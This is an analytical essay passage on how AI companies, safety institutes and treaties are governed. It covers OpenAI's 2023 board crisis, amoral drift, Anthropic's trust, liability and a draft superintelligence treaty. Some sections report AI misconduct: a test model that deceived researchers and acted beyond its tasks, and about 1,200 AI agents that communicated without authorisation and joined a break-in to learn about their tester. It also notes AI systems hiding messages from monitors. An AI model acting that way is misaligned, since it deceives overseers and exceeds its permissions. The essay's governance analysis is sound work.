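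In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed chief executive Sam Altman, saying he was "not consistently candid" with it (TheWrap, *OpenAI Leadership Shakeup as President Quits After CEO Sam Altman’s Removal*). About 700 of the company's 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. Altman returned within days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left.

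The dispute may not have been about safety. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, said the aim had been to make OpenAI better able to achieve its mission. But the law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed the events for the company, found that the board's decision to remove Altman did not arise from concerns about product safety or the pace of development, according to 9to5Mac (2024). The law firm blamed a breakdown of trust. In its summary of the review, OpenAI says that the board acted within its discretion but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal.

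Whatever the directors' motives, a company that sought only profit would hardly have dismissed a successful chief executive without warning its main investor, and while one that pursued only its mission might have done so, it would probably not have reversed the decision within a week. A defender of the mission could reply that a laboratory without researchers cannot benefit anyone, so the board served the mission by giving way. The coalition view explains the reversal more directly. The board had the legal authority, but the employees and Microsoft supplied the labour and computing power. Altman had said earlier that OpenAI's work would be "effectively paralyzed" if Microsoft cut off its servers.

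The employees also had money at stake. They were waiting for a sale that would let them cash in some of their shares at a price that valued the company at about $80 billion, up from $29 billion in the previous sale. After the dismissal, outside investors considered valuing the shares at zero. But many employees may also have admired Altman or disliked how the board behaved, so their threat to leave doesn't show that money was their main motive.

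### Why keeping shareholders out may not be enough

The term "amoral drift" comes from the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales, who argued in 2017 that publicly traded companies tend to lose their social aims even if most shareholders support them. Suppose a company avoids polluting and its shares trade at $100. A bidder who plans to cut costs by polluting offers $110. Someone who owns 100 of the company's million shares would gain $1,000 by selling and has almost no chance of deciding whether the bid succeeds, so they sell, even if they would rather the company stayed clean. Directors who want to keep control expect this and adopt the polluting plan themselves.

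The theory can't explain what happened at OpenAI, which had no scattered public shareholders, so *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* adapts it. Start-ups have little cash, so they pay scarce staff and suppliers partly in shares. The chapter calls them "superstakeholders". They want profit as much as any investor does, and they can also cripple the company by leaving. OpenAI and Anthropic protected their boards from shareholders but left them exposed to employees and large technology companies. The chapter concludes that both will probably drift towards maximising profit.

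One possible remedy is to give employees more shares if the company meets its safety goals. But safety is hard to measure, and whoever measures it would control everyone's pay. These awards also usually pay out after about three years, while some dangers may take much longer to appear. Another is to pay staff in cash and borrow from lenders who accept a lower return in exchange for social benefits, but there may be too few such lenders to fund an AI company.

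Fried and Reiter (2026) argue in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, a post about their research, that the people guarding these companies' missions can do too much, whereas critics usually worry that they will do too little. When Unilever bought the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it accepted independent directors who could overrule it to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 the directors announced that Ben & Jerry's would not renew its Israeli licence, because they thought sales there conflicted with the mission. After boycotts and lawsuits, Unilever gave the Israeli licensee everything it needed to sell the ice cream permanently. The directors had harmed investors and brought about the opposite of what they intended.

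Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter see the same pattern at OpenAI, where several safety-minded researchers eventually left to found competitors. They know of only three companies that have ever had guardians of this kind, including Anthropic, so the pattern rests on two cases. Nobody can observe how safe OpenAI would have become if the board had left Altman in place. But on both their account and the theory of superstakeholders, a legal right to overrule investors does little for a board if the people the company depends on can leave.

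### How state officials changed OpenAI's restructuring

In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. The nonprofit that oversaw the business would have received a large shareholding but lost its oversight role. Someone who thought the company wanted profit could have predicted this proposal. OpenAI said it needed the change because developing AGI would cost far more than it could raise from donors or from investors whose returns were capped.

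The company did not get its original plan. Under Delaware law, the state's attorney general represents the people a charity is meant to benefit, which in OpenAI's case means everyone. Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists the conditions that Kathy Jennings, the attorney general, secured before she agreed not to object:

- The nonprofit appoints all the new corporation's directors and can remove them.
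- On safety and security, directors may consider only the mission, and must ignore shareholders' financial interests.
- A safety committee of the nonprofit can halt the release of a model, even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it.
- The chair of that committee may not sit on the corporation's board.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, obtained similar terms. In their agreement (California Attorney General, 2025), OpenAI also promised his office regular meetings and 21 days' notice before the nonprofit consents to a change in the corporation's mission or control.

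*Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025) reports that the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owned shares worth about $130 billion after the restructuring. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft's 27% stake was worth around $135 billion, which implies that the Foundation owned about 26%. The Foundation nevertheless chooses the whole board.

It is unclear whether the Foundation will use this power. Robert Weissman, a critic of the deal, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that its control is "illusory" because it has never imposed its values on the business. Its board arguably tried to do so in 2023 and failed. Fried and Reiter note that the Foundation put all but one of its own directors on the corporation's board, so nearly the same people would have to overrule themselves. According to Not For Private Gain, a campaign group, the public kept the promise to help a safer rival,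 which the original proposal would have dropped by default. But the group says the public lost the nonprofit's right to govern AGI once it exists.

OpenAI also removed the word "safely" from the mission statement in its 2024 tax return, as the management scholar Alnoor Ebrahim noticed. But the mission in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation stayed in force and the charter still has a section on safety, which makes the removal a weaker sign of drift.

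The coalition view explains this compromise well, but only if the attorneys general count as part of the coalition. An observer in 2024 who counted only the staff, the investors and Microsoft would have expected the nonprofit to lose control.

The courts have not decided whether OpenAI betrayed its purpose. Elon Musk, who helped fund the nonprofit and later started a rival company, sued in 2024, accusing Altman of betraying it. In May 2026 a jury found that Musk had sued too late. The Decoder (2026) reports that the jurors answered only questions about the time limit. Musk said he would appeal.

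### The model that OpenAI did not release

In 2026 OpenAI twice held back its models over safety, whereas a company simply drifting towards profit should release its best models as soon as it can sell them. In August it paused parts of its work on a model called Astra because of the risk of cyberattacks. According to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), this may have been the first time a leading developer had publicly slowed down a model for that reason. At the end of September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

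The second decision looks expensive, because OpenAI had planned to launch the model in October and expected it to be much better at working without human help. But in internal tests, the model tried to deceive researchers and took actions beyond its assigned tasks, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Gangwar (2026), *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*.

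This counts against the simplest account of drift. It is weaker evidence that the mission guided the decision, because a company seeking long-term profit could have made the same choice. Customers might sue or leave over a model that lies to them and exceeds its instructions, and OpenAI still had several other new models to sell, all released that month.

A model that worked well for paying customers but endangered other people would separate the two goals. The release of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September comes closer to this. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes it as the company's first model to reach its "Critical" level of cyber capability, meaning that with the right tools it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released it with stronger protections against misuse. According to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*, the company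 also acknowledged that the model's written reasoning was substantially harder to monitor than an earlier model's.

The August pause and the extra protections can be cited as evidence that the company follows its mission, and the release as evidence that it follows profit. We could better judge between these readings if we knew what the company would have done had the protections proved much more expensive. Evidence that the Foundation's safety committee had stopped a release against the wishes of the corporation's managers would be more useful still, because the 2025 conditions were meant to make that possible.

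### Anthropic's trust and its abandoned pledge

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. According to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), its legal purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. It has been a public benefit corporation for longer than OpenAI, and it added the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trustees have no financial stake in the company, but they hold a special class of shares that lets them elect some of its directors. The portion of the board they elect was designed to grow over time, and Anthropic says their appointees now form a majority.

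The Trust is less independent than this suggests. A large enough majority of shareholders can abolish it and remove the directors it appointed, a power Fried and Reiter call a "kill switch". They think this makes a crisis like OpenAI's much less likely, because the trustees will hesitate to provoke investors. That hesitation also makes the Trust a weaker protection for the mission. The rules for suing the trustees also favor investors. According to the company's legal advisers, only Anthropic and large enough groups of long-term shareholders can sue. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* observes that shareholders might sue trustees who cost them money, but presumably not trustees who allow a profitable but unsafe strategy.

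That chapter predicted in March 2025 that Anthropic would drift. In February 2026 the company weakened its Responsible Scaling Policy, the document that sets out how it will handle dangerous capabilities. Earlier versions committed it to pause if it could not make its models safe enough, whatever its competitors did. The new version dropped these commitments and relied more on published safety goals and regular reports on risk. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do useful safety research.

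The change is what we would expect from the chapter, but it does not confirm the chapter's explanation, which was pressure from staff and technology companies that own shares. Anthropic attributes the change to competitors instead. An agent that really wanted AI to benefit humanity might also abandon a pledge it thought would do no good. Like OpenAI's appeal to the cost of research, Anthropic's argument could be correct, but it also permits what the company's investors would want.

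By this argument, a company that gave up pausing alone because it would not work should want rules that make everyone pause together, and outsiders can check whether it does. The evidence is mixed. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the heads of leading AI companies called for a slowdown in September 2026. But according to *Not a safe AI company* (Constantin, 2026), the nonprofit Center for AI Safety accuses Anthropic of lobbying to weaken AI safety bills. A company gives up little by calling for a slowdown, so its position on particular bills is better evidence of what it wants.

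The Center made this accusation while promoting *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which it organised and published on 18 November 2026. The signatories say that Anthropic warns about AI that improves itself and "yet races to build it first", and conclude that the company "is not a safe AI company". Some want AI development to stop, and others want it to go faster. Oliver Hart, who helped develop the theory of amoral drift, also signed. The number and variety of signatures show how widely people distrust the company's account of itself, but the signatures are not independent evidence about how it makes decisions.

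Anthropic sold shares to the public the next day, raising more than $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion (Hiscott and Hendrycks 2026, *AISN #86*). Hart and Zingales's original theory was about listed companies, so it now applies to Anthropic more directly. A bidder who bought enough voting shares could in principle use the kill switch to remove the Trust. But if trustees and investors never clash in public, it will be hard to tell whether the trustees are quietly influencing decisions, agree with the managers or fear that the Trust will be abolished.

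### Two government institutes with new names

Britain set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 to test advanced models and reduce the risk that rapid progress in AI would take the country by surprise. The institute is part of a government department, so ministers can change its purpose without asking Parliament. In February 2025 they renamed it the AI Security Institute and said it would focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and not on bias or freedom of speech.

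The institute's work changed less than its name. It had tested models for dangerous chemical, biological and cyber capabilities from the beginning, and the main addition was a team working on criminal misuse. It also kept studying subjects that few people would call security. Its researchers helped run a 2025 experiment with nearly 77,000 participants on how well chatbots change people's political opinions. Its December 2026 report on monitoring is about whether people can still oversee the most capable AI systems, which was also a central worry before the name change.

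The American institute changed more. The Department of Commerce had created it to carry out parts of President Biden's executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. That June, the department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It still tests models for cyber and biological risks, but it also became the industry's main contact in government and was told to assess foreign AI systems and oppose foreign rules that burden American companies. In September 2025 it published a comparison of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with American ones, reporting that agents built on one DeepSeek model were on average 12 times more likely than those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions. The finding is about safety, but it also helps American companies compete.

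The British institute found ways to keep studying the same dangers whatever ministers called them, as an institute with a goal of its own would be expected to do. The UN refugee agency similarly found new donors when governments would not pay. But a simpler explanation for the British case is that ministers kept most of the staff, whose skills had not changed, and did not object to most of their work. In the United States, a new government wanted something different and got some of it, as one would expect of a delegate whose principal has changed.

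Neither renaming forced an institute to choose between its original purpose and the people in charge of it. A clearer test would come if one of the institutes found a serious danger in a model that its government was eager to promote. Both also rely largely on voluntary early access from companies, so their staff would have to consider whether they might lose the chance to test the next model if they published the result.

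## Whether treating institutions as agents improves AI governance

A regulator can fine a company or inspect a data centre without deciding whether institutions have goals. Treating institutions as agents is useful in practice only if it leads to better decisions. Supporters say it helps settle who should answer for harm done by AI and lets governments learn from centuries of dealing with companies and states.

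### Who should answer for what an AI system does

A self-driving car might kill a pedestrian even though its maker, its owner and the regulator all took proper care. We would hold a human driver responsible for the same act, but in this case nobody is fully to blame. List calls this a responsibility gap. The law can fill similar gaps by holding a company responsible in its own right, and he thinks regulators could treat AI in much the same way.

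Having nobody else to blame is not enough. On List's account, an entity is fit to be held responsible only if it meets three conditions:

- **Moral agency.** It can judge which of its options are right or wrong, and act on that judgement.
- **Knowledge.** It has the information it needs to make the judgement, or can reasonably get it.
- **Control.** It can choose between its options.

A company might meet these conditions if it has an ethics committee that can stop a project. List proposes that society license powerful organisations in high-stakes work only if they have such structures. He proposes a similar rule for AI systems that make serious decisions in medicine, finance or war. Either the system must be fit to be held responsible, or a legal representative must take full responsibility for what it does. Insurance or other funds might have to back this up. He wants to stop companies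 from escaping liability by saying that "the algorithm did it".

List's fallback is strict liability, under which an owner or operator pays for any harm the system does, even if they did nothing wrong. The food industry already operates under similar rules.

A published reply, *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, objects to both halves of the proposal. It argues that requiring moral agency could keep very useful systems off the market. A diagnostic program might make fewer mistakes than doctors even if it couldn't reason about right and wrong, and regulators could still test it and withdraw it if it became dangerous. The reply also objects that strict liability makes someone pay in full for harm that is assumed not to be fully their fault. It adds that people who run a company have agreed to a recognised legal role, while nobody has an equivalent role for an AI system that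 keeps changing after its sale. For medical AI, it suggests a no-fault insurance scheme, which would compensate patients without blaming anyone.

Strict liability could lead a hospital to reject a program that makes fewer mistakes than its doctors. Suppose the doctors misdiagnose 50 patients a year, the program would misdiagnose only 30, and compensation is $100,000 per mistake. If the hospital must pay for all of the program's mistakes, but only for the ten of the doctors' mistakes that result from negligence, it would pay $3 million a year with the program and $1 million with the doctors. Applying the same rule to both would remove this bias against the program, and so would a no-fault fund. But a fund that charged every hospital the same amount would give none of them a reason to reduce mistakes.

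The reply's technical objection has weakened since it appeared, because current language models can discuss moral reasons in detail and refuse requests on moral grounds. A regulator applying List's rule would still have to check that these reasons guide what a model does when it is not being monitored. This is the oversight problem again, and the comparison with companies does not solve it, because a company's managers can also ignore the excellent reasons its ethics committee gives.

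### What states can teach about powerful AI

Elsner (2025) argues in *The state as a model for AI control and alignment* that superintelligence has a precedent in states, although people who worry about it often assume that nothing like it has ever existed. He thinks that the best candidates for superintelligence in practice are systems of many cooperating agents, and that states already combine different intelligences to achieve what no individual could. States also have some of the problems that researchers expect of advanced AI, including delegates who serve their own interests and a tendency to seek power and survival whatever their other goals.

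Political philosophy therefore offers some suggestions. One is the liberal idea of checks and balances, which carries over best to AI systems that different organisations have built for different purposes, because copies of one model tend to share the same faults. Another is Hannah Arendt's account of legitimacy, which holds that a government's power depends on the continuing support of many people. But *The state as a model for AI control and alignment* also warns that computers could reduce the number of people who must agree before a state can act. This is similar to Kulveit and colleagues' worry about gradual disempowerment, and it means that the state could become a less reassuring model for AI control as AI becomes more powerful.

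Treating states as agents can also correct forecasts. *AI Researchers Don't Understand the State* argues that people who study AI often picture the future as a game between AI companies, with governments in the background. A company that planned to stop everyone else from building dangerous AI would need power over every government on Earth, and governments would probably not allow that. An analyst can see this by asking what each government could do and what its officials would probably want, without needing a theory of group agents.

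Some of the lessons do not depend on agency. The essay *The Third Artificial Intelligence* (2026) discusses a paper by Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, who groups machines, bureaucracies and markets together because all three process more information than any person could. Each reduces a complicated world to a few inputs, such as entries on a form or prices. Danzig concludes that people should supervise intelligent machines as they supervise staff, with probation, audits, gradual promotion and the possibility of removal, rather than rely on a single test before use. This is good advice even if, as the essay maintains, AI, markets and states do not want anything.

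### Building institutions for AI systems

In July 2026, about 1,200 AI systems were taking part in cybersecurity tests inside OpenAI, where each was supposed to work alone. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (Törnberg, 2026) reports that they found an unauthorised way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They divided up the work, and about 700 of them joined a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to learn about the system that was testing them. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) reports that one system noted the attack was outside its intended task but continued, reasoning "task impossible, peers doing it".

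Events like this suggest that developers need to design the rules of a group of AI systems as well as its members. *Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) proposes doing so with a "governance graph", a public map of the statuses a system can have and what moves it between them. In one version, a system starts as active. Successive violations move it to a warning, then a fine, then suspension, and good behaviour can restore it. One program monitors public records of what the systems do, and another imposes the penalties.

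The aim is to make obeying the rules the most profitable choice, whatever a system's private goals. Suppose two pricing programs can each earn an extra $10,000 a week by colluding. If the monitor catches them half the time, the fine has to exceed $20,000 to make collusion unprofitable. The approach therefore depends on detecting violations, and Pierucci and colleagues themselves cite research showing that AI systems can hide messages in innocent-looking text.

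Pierucci and colleagues also argue that rules are easier to check than systems. A group of 100 systems contains 4,950 pairs that might behave badly together, while the governance graph stays the same size however many systems join. But the rules are harder to check than this comparison suggests, because a designer has to know how much the systems could gain by breaking them, including by working together, to show that the penalties are high enough. Pierucci and colleagues accept that their approach moves the alignment problem from the design of agents to the design of institutions.

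Törnberg is more cautious about borrowing from human institutions, which often rely on lasting identities and reputations. An AI system can be one of many copies, and its operator can replace it overnight. He therefore offers seven principles as hypotheses to test:

1. Members who benefit from shared work should contribute to it.
2. Those in authority should have to justify their decisions, and others should be able to appeal.
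3. Different people or systems should do jobs that call for different kinds of judgement.
4. Judgements should come from independent sources, not from copies of one model.
5. The institution should reward criticism and correct mistakes.
6. Humans should set the goals and the acceptable risks, and leave AI systems some freedom over methods.
7. The institution should revise its own rules as it learns how members respond.

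Researchers can test such rules by giving identical groups of AI systems the same task under different rules, which nobody can do with human societies. Törnberg has set up MoltJournal, a journal for AI systems that do research, which puts several of the principles into practice. The systems' operators must earn credits by reviewing other work before they can submit their own. He points out that this could encourage superficial reviews or collusion, so the reviews also need to be checked.

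Both proposals are about institutions in North's sense, as rules that shape what agents do, and neither requires the institution itself to be an agent. They support learning from the study of institutions, but are weak evidence that it helps to think of a company or state as wanting something.

### A company that AI systems would run

A third proposal does create new group agents. When one AI system hires others, copies itself and then shuts the copies down, a court may be unable to tell which of them caused a given harm. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) argues that the law needs to trace each action to a human who can answer for it. The law also needs to identify a lasting entity with stable goals that it can reward or punish directly, because people cannot watch everything their AI systems do.

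Their solution is the "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, which humans would own and AI systems would run. It could hold property, sign contracts and appear in court. Each action would carry a digital certificate, which others could check against a public register. The system in charge could issue limited permissions, for example letting one copy read settings and another spend up to $100. The A-corp would be responsible for anything done with its certificate, even if a subordinate system misused it.

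Yonathan Arbel, Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib expect A-corps to become coherent agents without anyone having to look inside the AI systems. They argue that whatever a system's goals, it needs money and computing power to pursue them, so the system in charge of an A-corp will share control only with systems whose goals match its own. A-corps that share control carelessly will waste their resources and go out of business. Those that survive will respond to the threat of damages much as companies do.

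This threat works only if the A-corp has enough to lose. Suppose an A-corp owns $50,000, and a risky shortcut would earn it $20,000 but has a 10% chance of causing $5 million of harm. The expected harm is $500,000, but with limited liability the A-corp can lose only what it owns. Its expected loss is about $5,000, or $7,000 if the court also takes the profit, so it will take the shortcut. Arbel and colleagues favour limited liability as a starting point, but they note that courts can already make owners pay when a company has too little capital, and they would accept unlimited liability if experience showed a need for it. Compulsory insurance would also help.

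Their selection argument also depends on the same conditions as Friedman's. A-corps might coordinate poorly for years and still survive, as some retail chains do despite setting prices poorly, and one that coordinates well might use that ability to evade the law. A-corps could also end up owning much of the economy. Arbel and colleagues answer that governments could tax them and voters could restrict them, but this is less convincing if voters' influence declines at the same time, as Kulveit and colleagues fear.

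### Harm that does not depend on any particular agent

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Andrew Critch introduces processes that tend to continue regardless of which agents carry out each step. His example is a group of friends walking to a restaurant. If one of them wanders off, the rest keep going and the stray soon catches up, and it makes little difference who walks in front.

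Critch's main case is a story about automation. Companies adopt software that does managers' work, because those that don't adopt it fall behind. The most automated companies trade with one another ever faster, and regulators lose track of what they are doing. Eventually the companies use up resources that people need to live. Critch retells the story with engineers losing their jobs before managers, and again with banks automating to keep up, and both versions end the same way. In his view, fixing or closing one company would not be enough, because competition would push others into its place.

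The story could end badly even if the companies were aligned with their shareholders. A company that truly served its shareholders might automate just as fully and use its wealth to keep them safe, but companies that each serve their own shareholders can still produce a result that all of them regret. Suppose each of ten AI companies can gain 5 by dropping a slow safety test, but each company that drops it creates a risk that costs all ten companies 1. Dropping the test leaves a company 4 better off, whatever the others do. If all ten drop it, each gains 5 and loses 10, so each ends up 5 worse off than if they had all kept the test.

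The solution is a rule that binds all ten companies, and studying what any one of them wants would not reveal it. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who contributed to the idea, recommends examining the market's structure, including any monopolies, unions or captured regulators. Großmann argues more generally that even aligning a whole group of AI systems only moves the difficulty to the group's dealings with the rest of society. Full-stack alignment, which tries to align AI and institutions together, faces the same difficulty.

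Critch does not reject the agent view. He compares it and the process view to chemistry and biology, which describe the same body in different ways. Someone taking the agent view might give every company strong reasons not to harm people, while someone taking the process view might reduce the pressure to compete. Critch also says treating the process itself as an agent would cause more confusion than it is worth.

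### Misplaced responsibility and hidden conflicts

Toni Erskine, a scholar of international relations, accepts that organisations such as states can be moral agents but holds that machines cannot yet be. She warns that if soldiers and ministers treat a targeting system as though it could answer for its choices, the people who decided to use it may feel less responsible for the resulting deaths. An article on AIhub similarly objects to calling machines moral agents, and points out that the European Union has withdrawn its proposed directive on AI liability. Blaming the machine does more damage where the law gives victims little help in holding the people behind it liable.

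List answers that holding a group or a machine responsible does not excuse anyone. People remain responsible to the extent that they carried out a decision, authorised it or designed the system that made it. This view is consistent, but it depends on prosecutors pursuing both the company and the people in it. A prosecutor with a limited budget may settle for a payment from the company.

The language of alignment can also hide questions of power. Freestone, in *The perennial alignment problem*, argues that people have always needed control of their rulers, even rulers who share their interests. A kind ruler may change their mind or have a cruel successor. The statement "the country wants to win the AI race" also does not specify which citizens would gain from winning or bear the risks. The country may still be an agent, since List's definition allows its members to disagree, but an accurate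 description of its goals can omit what a citizen most needs to know.

### Four tools compared

The two views can be tested on tools that governments already use. The table shows what each view would lead a regulator to expect.

| Tool | Agent view | Coalition view |
|---|---|---|
| Fine on a firm | The firm stops once the expected fine exceeds the gain. | The result depends on whether the loss reaches the people who made the decision. |
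| Personal liability for officers | A firm with the same goal finds a more willing officer or another method. | An officer with something to lose blocks the decision. |
| Mission in a charter | The firm pursues the mission if its procedures apply it to decisions. | The mission matters if someone with power has a reason to enforce it. |
| Treaty limiting AI | A state complies while that serves it better than cheating. | Companies or ministries may break the limits even if their leaders want to comply. |

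On fines, the two views differ most over how far a regulator should look inside the firm. Suppose a firm gains $100 million from an offence and has a 25% chance of being caught. Under the agent view, the regulator should fine it more than $400 million and let it decide how to comply. Under the coalition view, the regulator should change the firm's bonuses, reporting lines or the power of its safety team, because the people who broke the rules may have left before the fine arrives. The US Federal Reserve combined the two approaches after the false accounts scandal at Wells Fargo. In 2018 it barred the whole bank from growing until it improved its governance and risk controls, and it did not lift the limit until 2025.

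To see how personal liability might work, suppose releasing an unsafe AI model would earn a company $50 million and its head of safety a $200,000 bonus. If approving the release carries a 5% chance of a penalty that would cost that person $10 million, their expected loss is $500,000, which exceeds the bonus, so they should refuse. The coalition view predicts this well. But the company could offer a bigger bonus, promise to cover the penalty or appoint someone less careful, as the agent view would predict. A sensible law would therefore also punish the company and forbid it to cover the penalty. Someone relying on only one view might overlook either the individual's incentives or the company's ability to change them.

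The agent view is most likely to mislead when applied to a **mission in a charter**, because it directs attention to the wording, as though the mission were a goal installed in a machine. At OpenAI, the mission mattered most when the attorneys general could hold up the restructuring. The coalition view suggests naming an enforcer who has money, information and independence. Wording still matters, because a vague mission gives the enforcer little to enforce. *The Third Artificial Intelligence* argues that attempts to rein in companies will fail unless societies change what financial markets reward, which would mean that no charter can do much alone.

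### A draft treaty on superintelligence

In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, published a draft called *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. Members would ban training runs that use more than 10<sup>24</sup> calculations, roughly a twentieth of the estimated amount for GPT-4. They would also track AI chips, check how owners use them and prohibit some kinds of research.

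The agent view adds little on **inspection**, because arms control has long assumed that governments may cheat to get what they want. The draft allows challenge inspections, in which one member can demand a check on another, as the Chemical Weapons Convention has since 1997. The coalition view is more helpful, because a government may not know about or control what its own laboratories are doing. In 1992 President Yeltsin admitted that the Soviet Union had run a secret biological weapons programme in breach of a treaty, and ordered it closed, but American and British officials doubted that the military had fully obeyed. Inspectors of AI research would therefore need to talk to scientists and engineers in private, and to protect those who report violations. The coalition view also explains why governments may not use a power that a treaty gives them. No government requested a challenge inspection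 in the first 25 years of the chemical weapons treaty, perhaps because accusing another state makes work harder for the diplomats who have to deal with it.

**Amendment** matters because a fixed limit on computing power becomes weaker as methods improve. If training becomes three times as efficient each year, after two years a developer can achieve within the limit what once took nine times as much computing. The draft allows its technical limits to be revised. Someone who knows the AI literature might call this corrigibility, but treaty lawyers devised such procedures earlier. The 1987 Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer lets members tighten limits on chemicals it already covers if two-thirds vote for the change, including majorities of both rich and poor countries. The change then binds even those who voted against it. The comparison with AI does suggest checking who could use the same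 procedure to loosen the limits, although constitutional lawyers ask that too.

The agent view is most useful for the standing body that would run the agreement. The draft's ban is meant to last only until AI development can go ahead safely. If the body that enforces the ban also advises on whether it is still needed, its staff will be advising on the future of their own jobs. Anyone who expects organisations to develop goals of their own would have a separate panel give that advice, as well as requiring regular reviews.

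On the coalition view, the opposite danger is that the body will do whatever its most powerful members want. In 2002 the United States led a successful campaign to dismiss José Bustani, the first head of the chemical weapons organisation, partway through his second term. An international tribunal later ruled the dismissal unlawful, but he did not return to the job. A secure term for the director and a budget that no single government could withhold would make such pressure less effective. But they would also make it harder for members to correct the body if it misused its powers.
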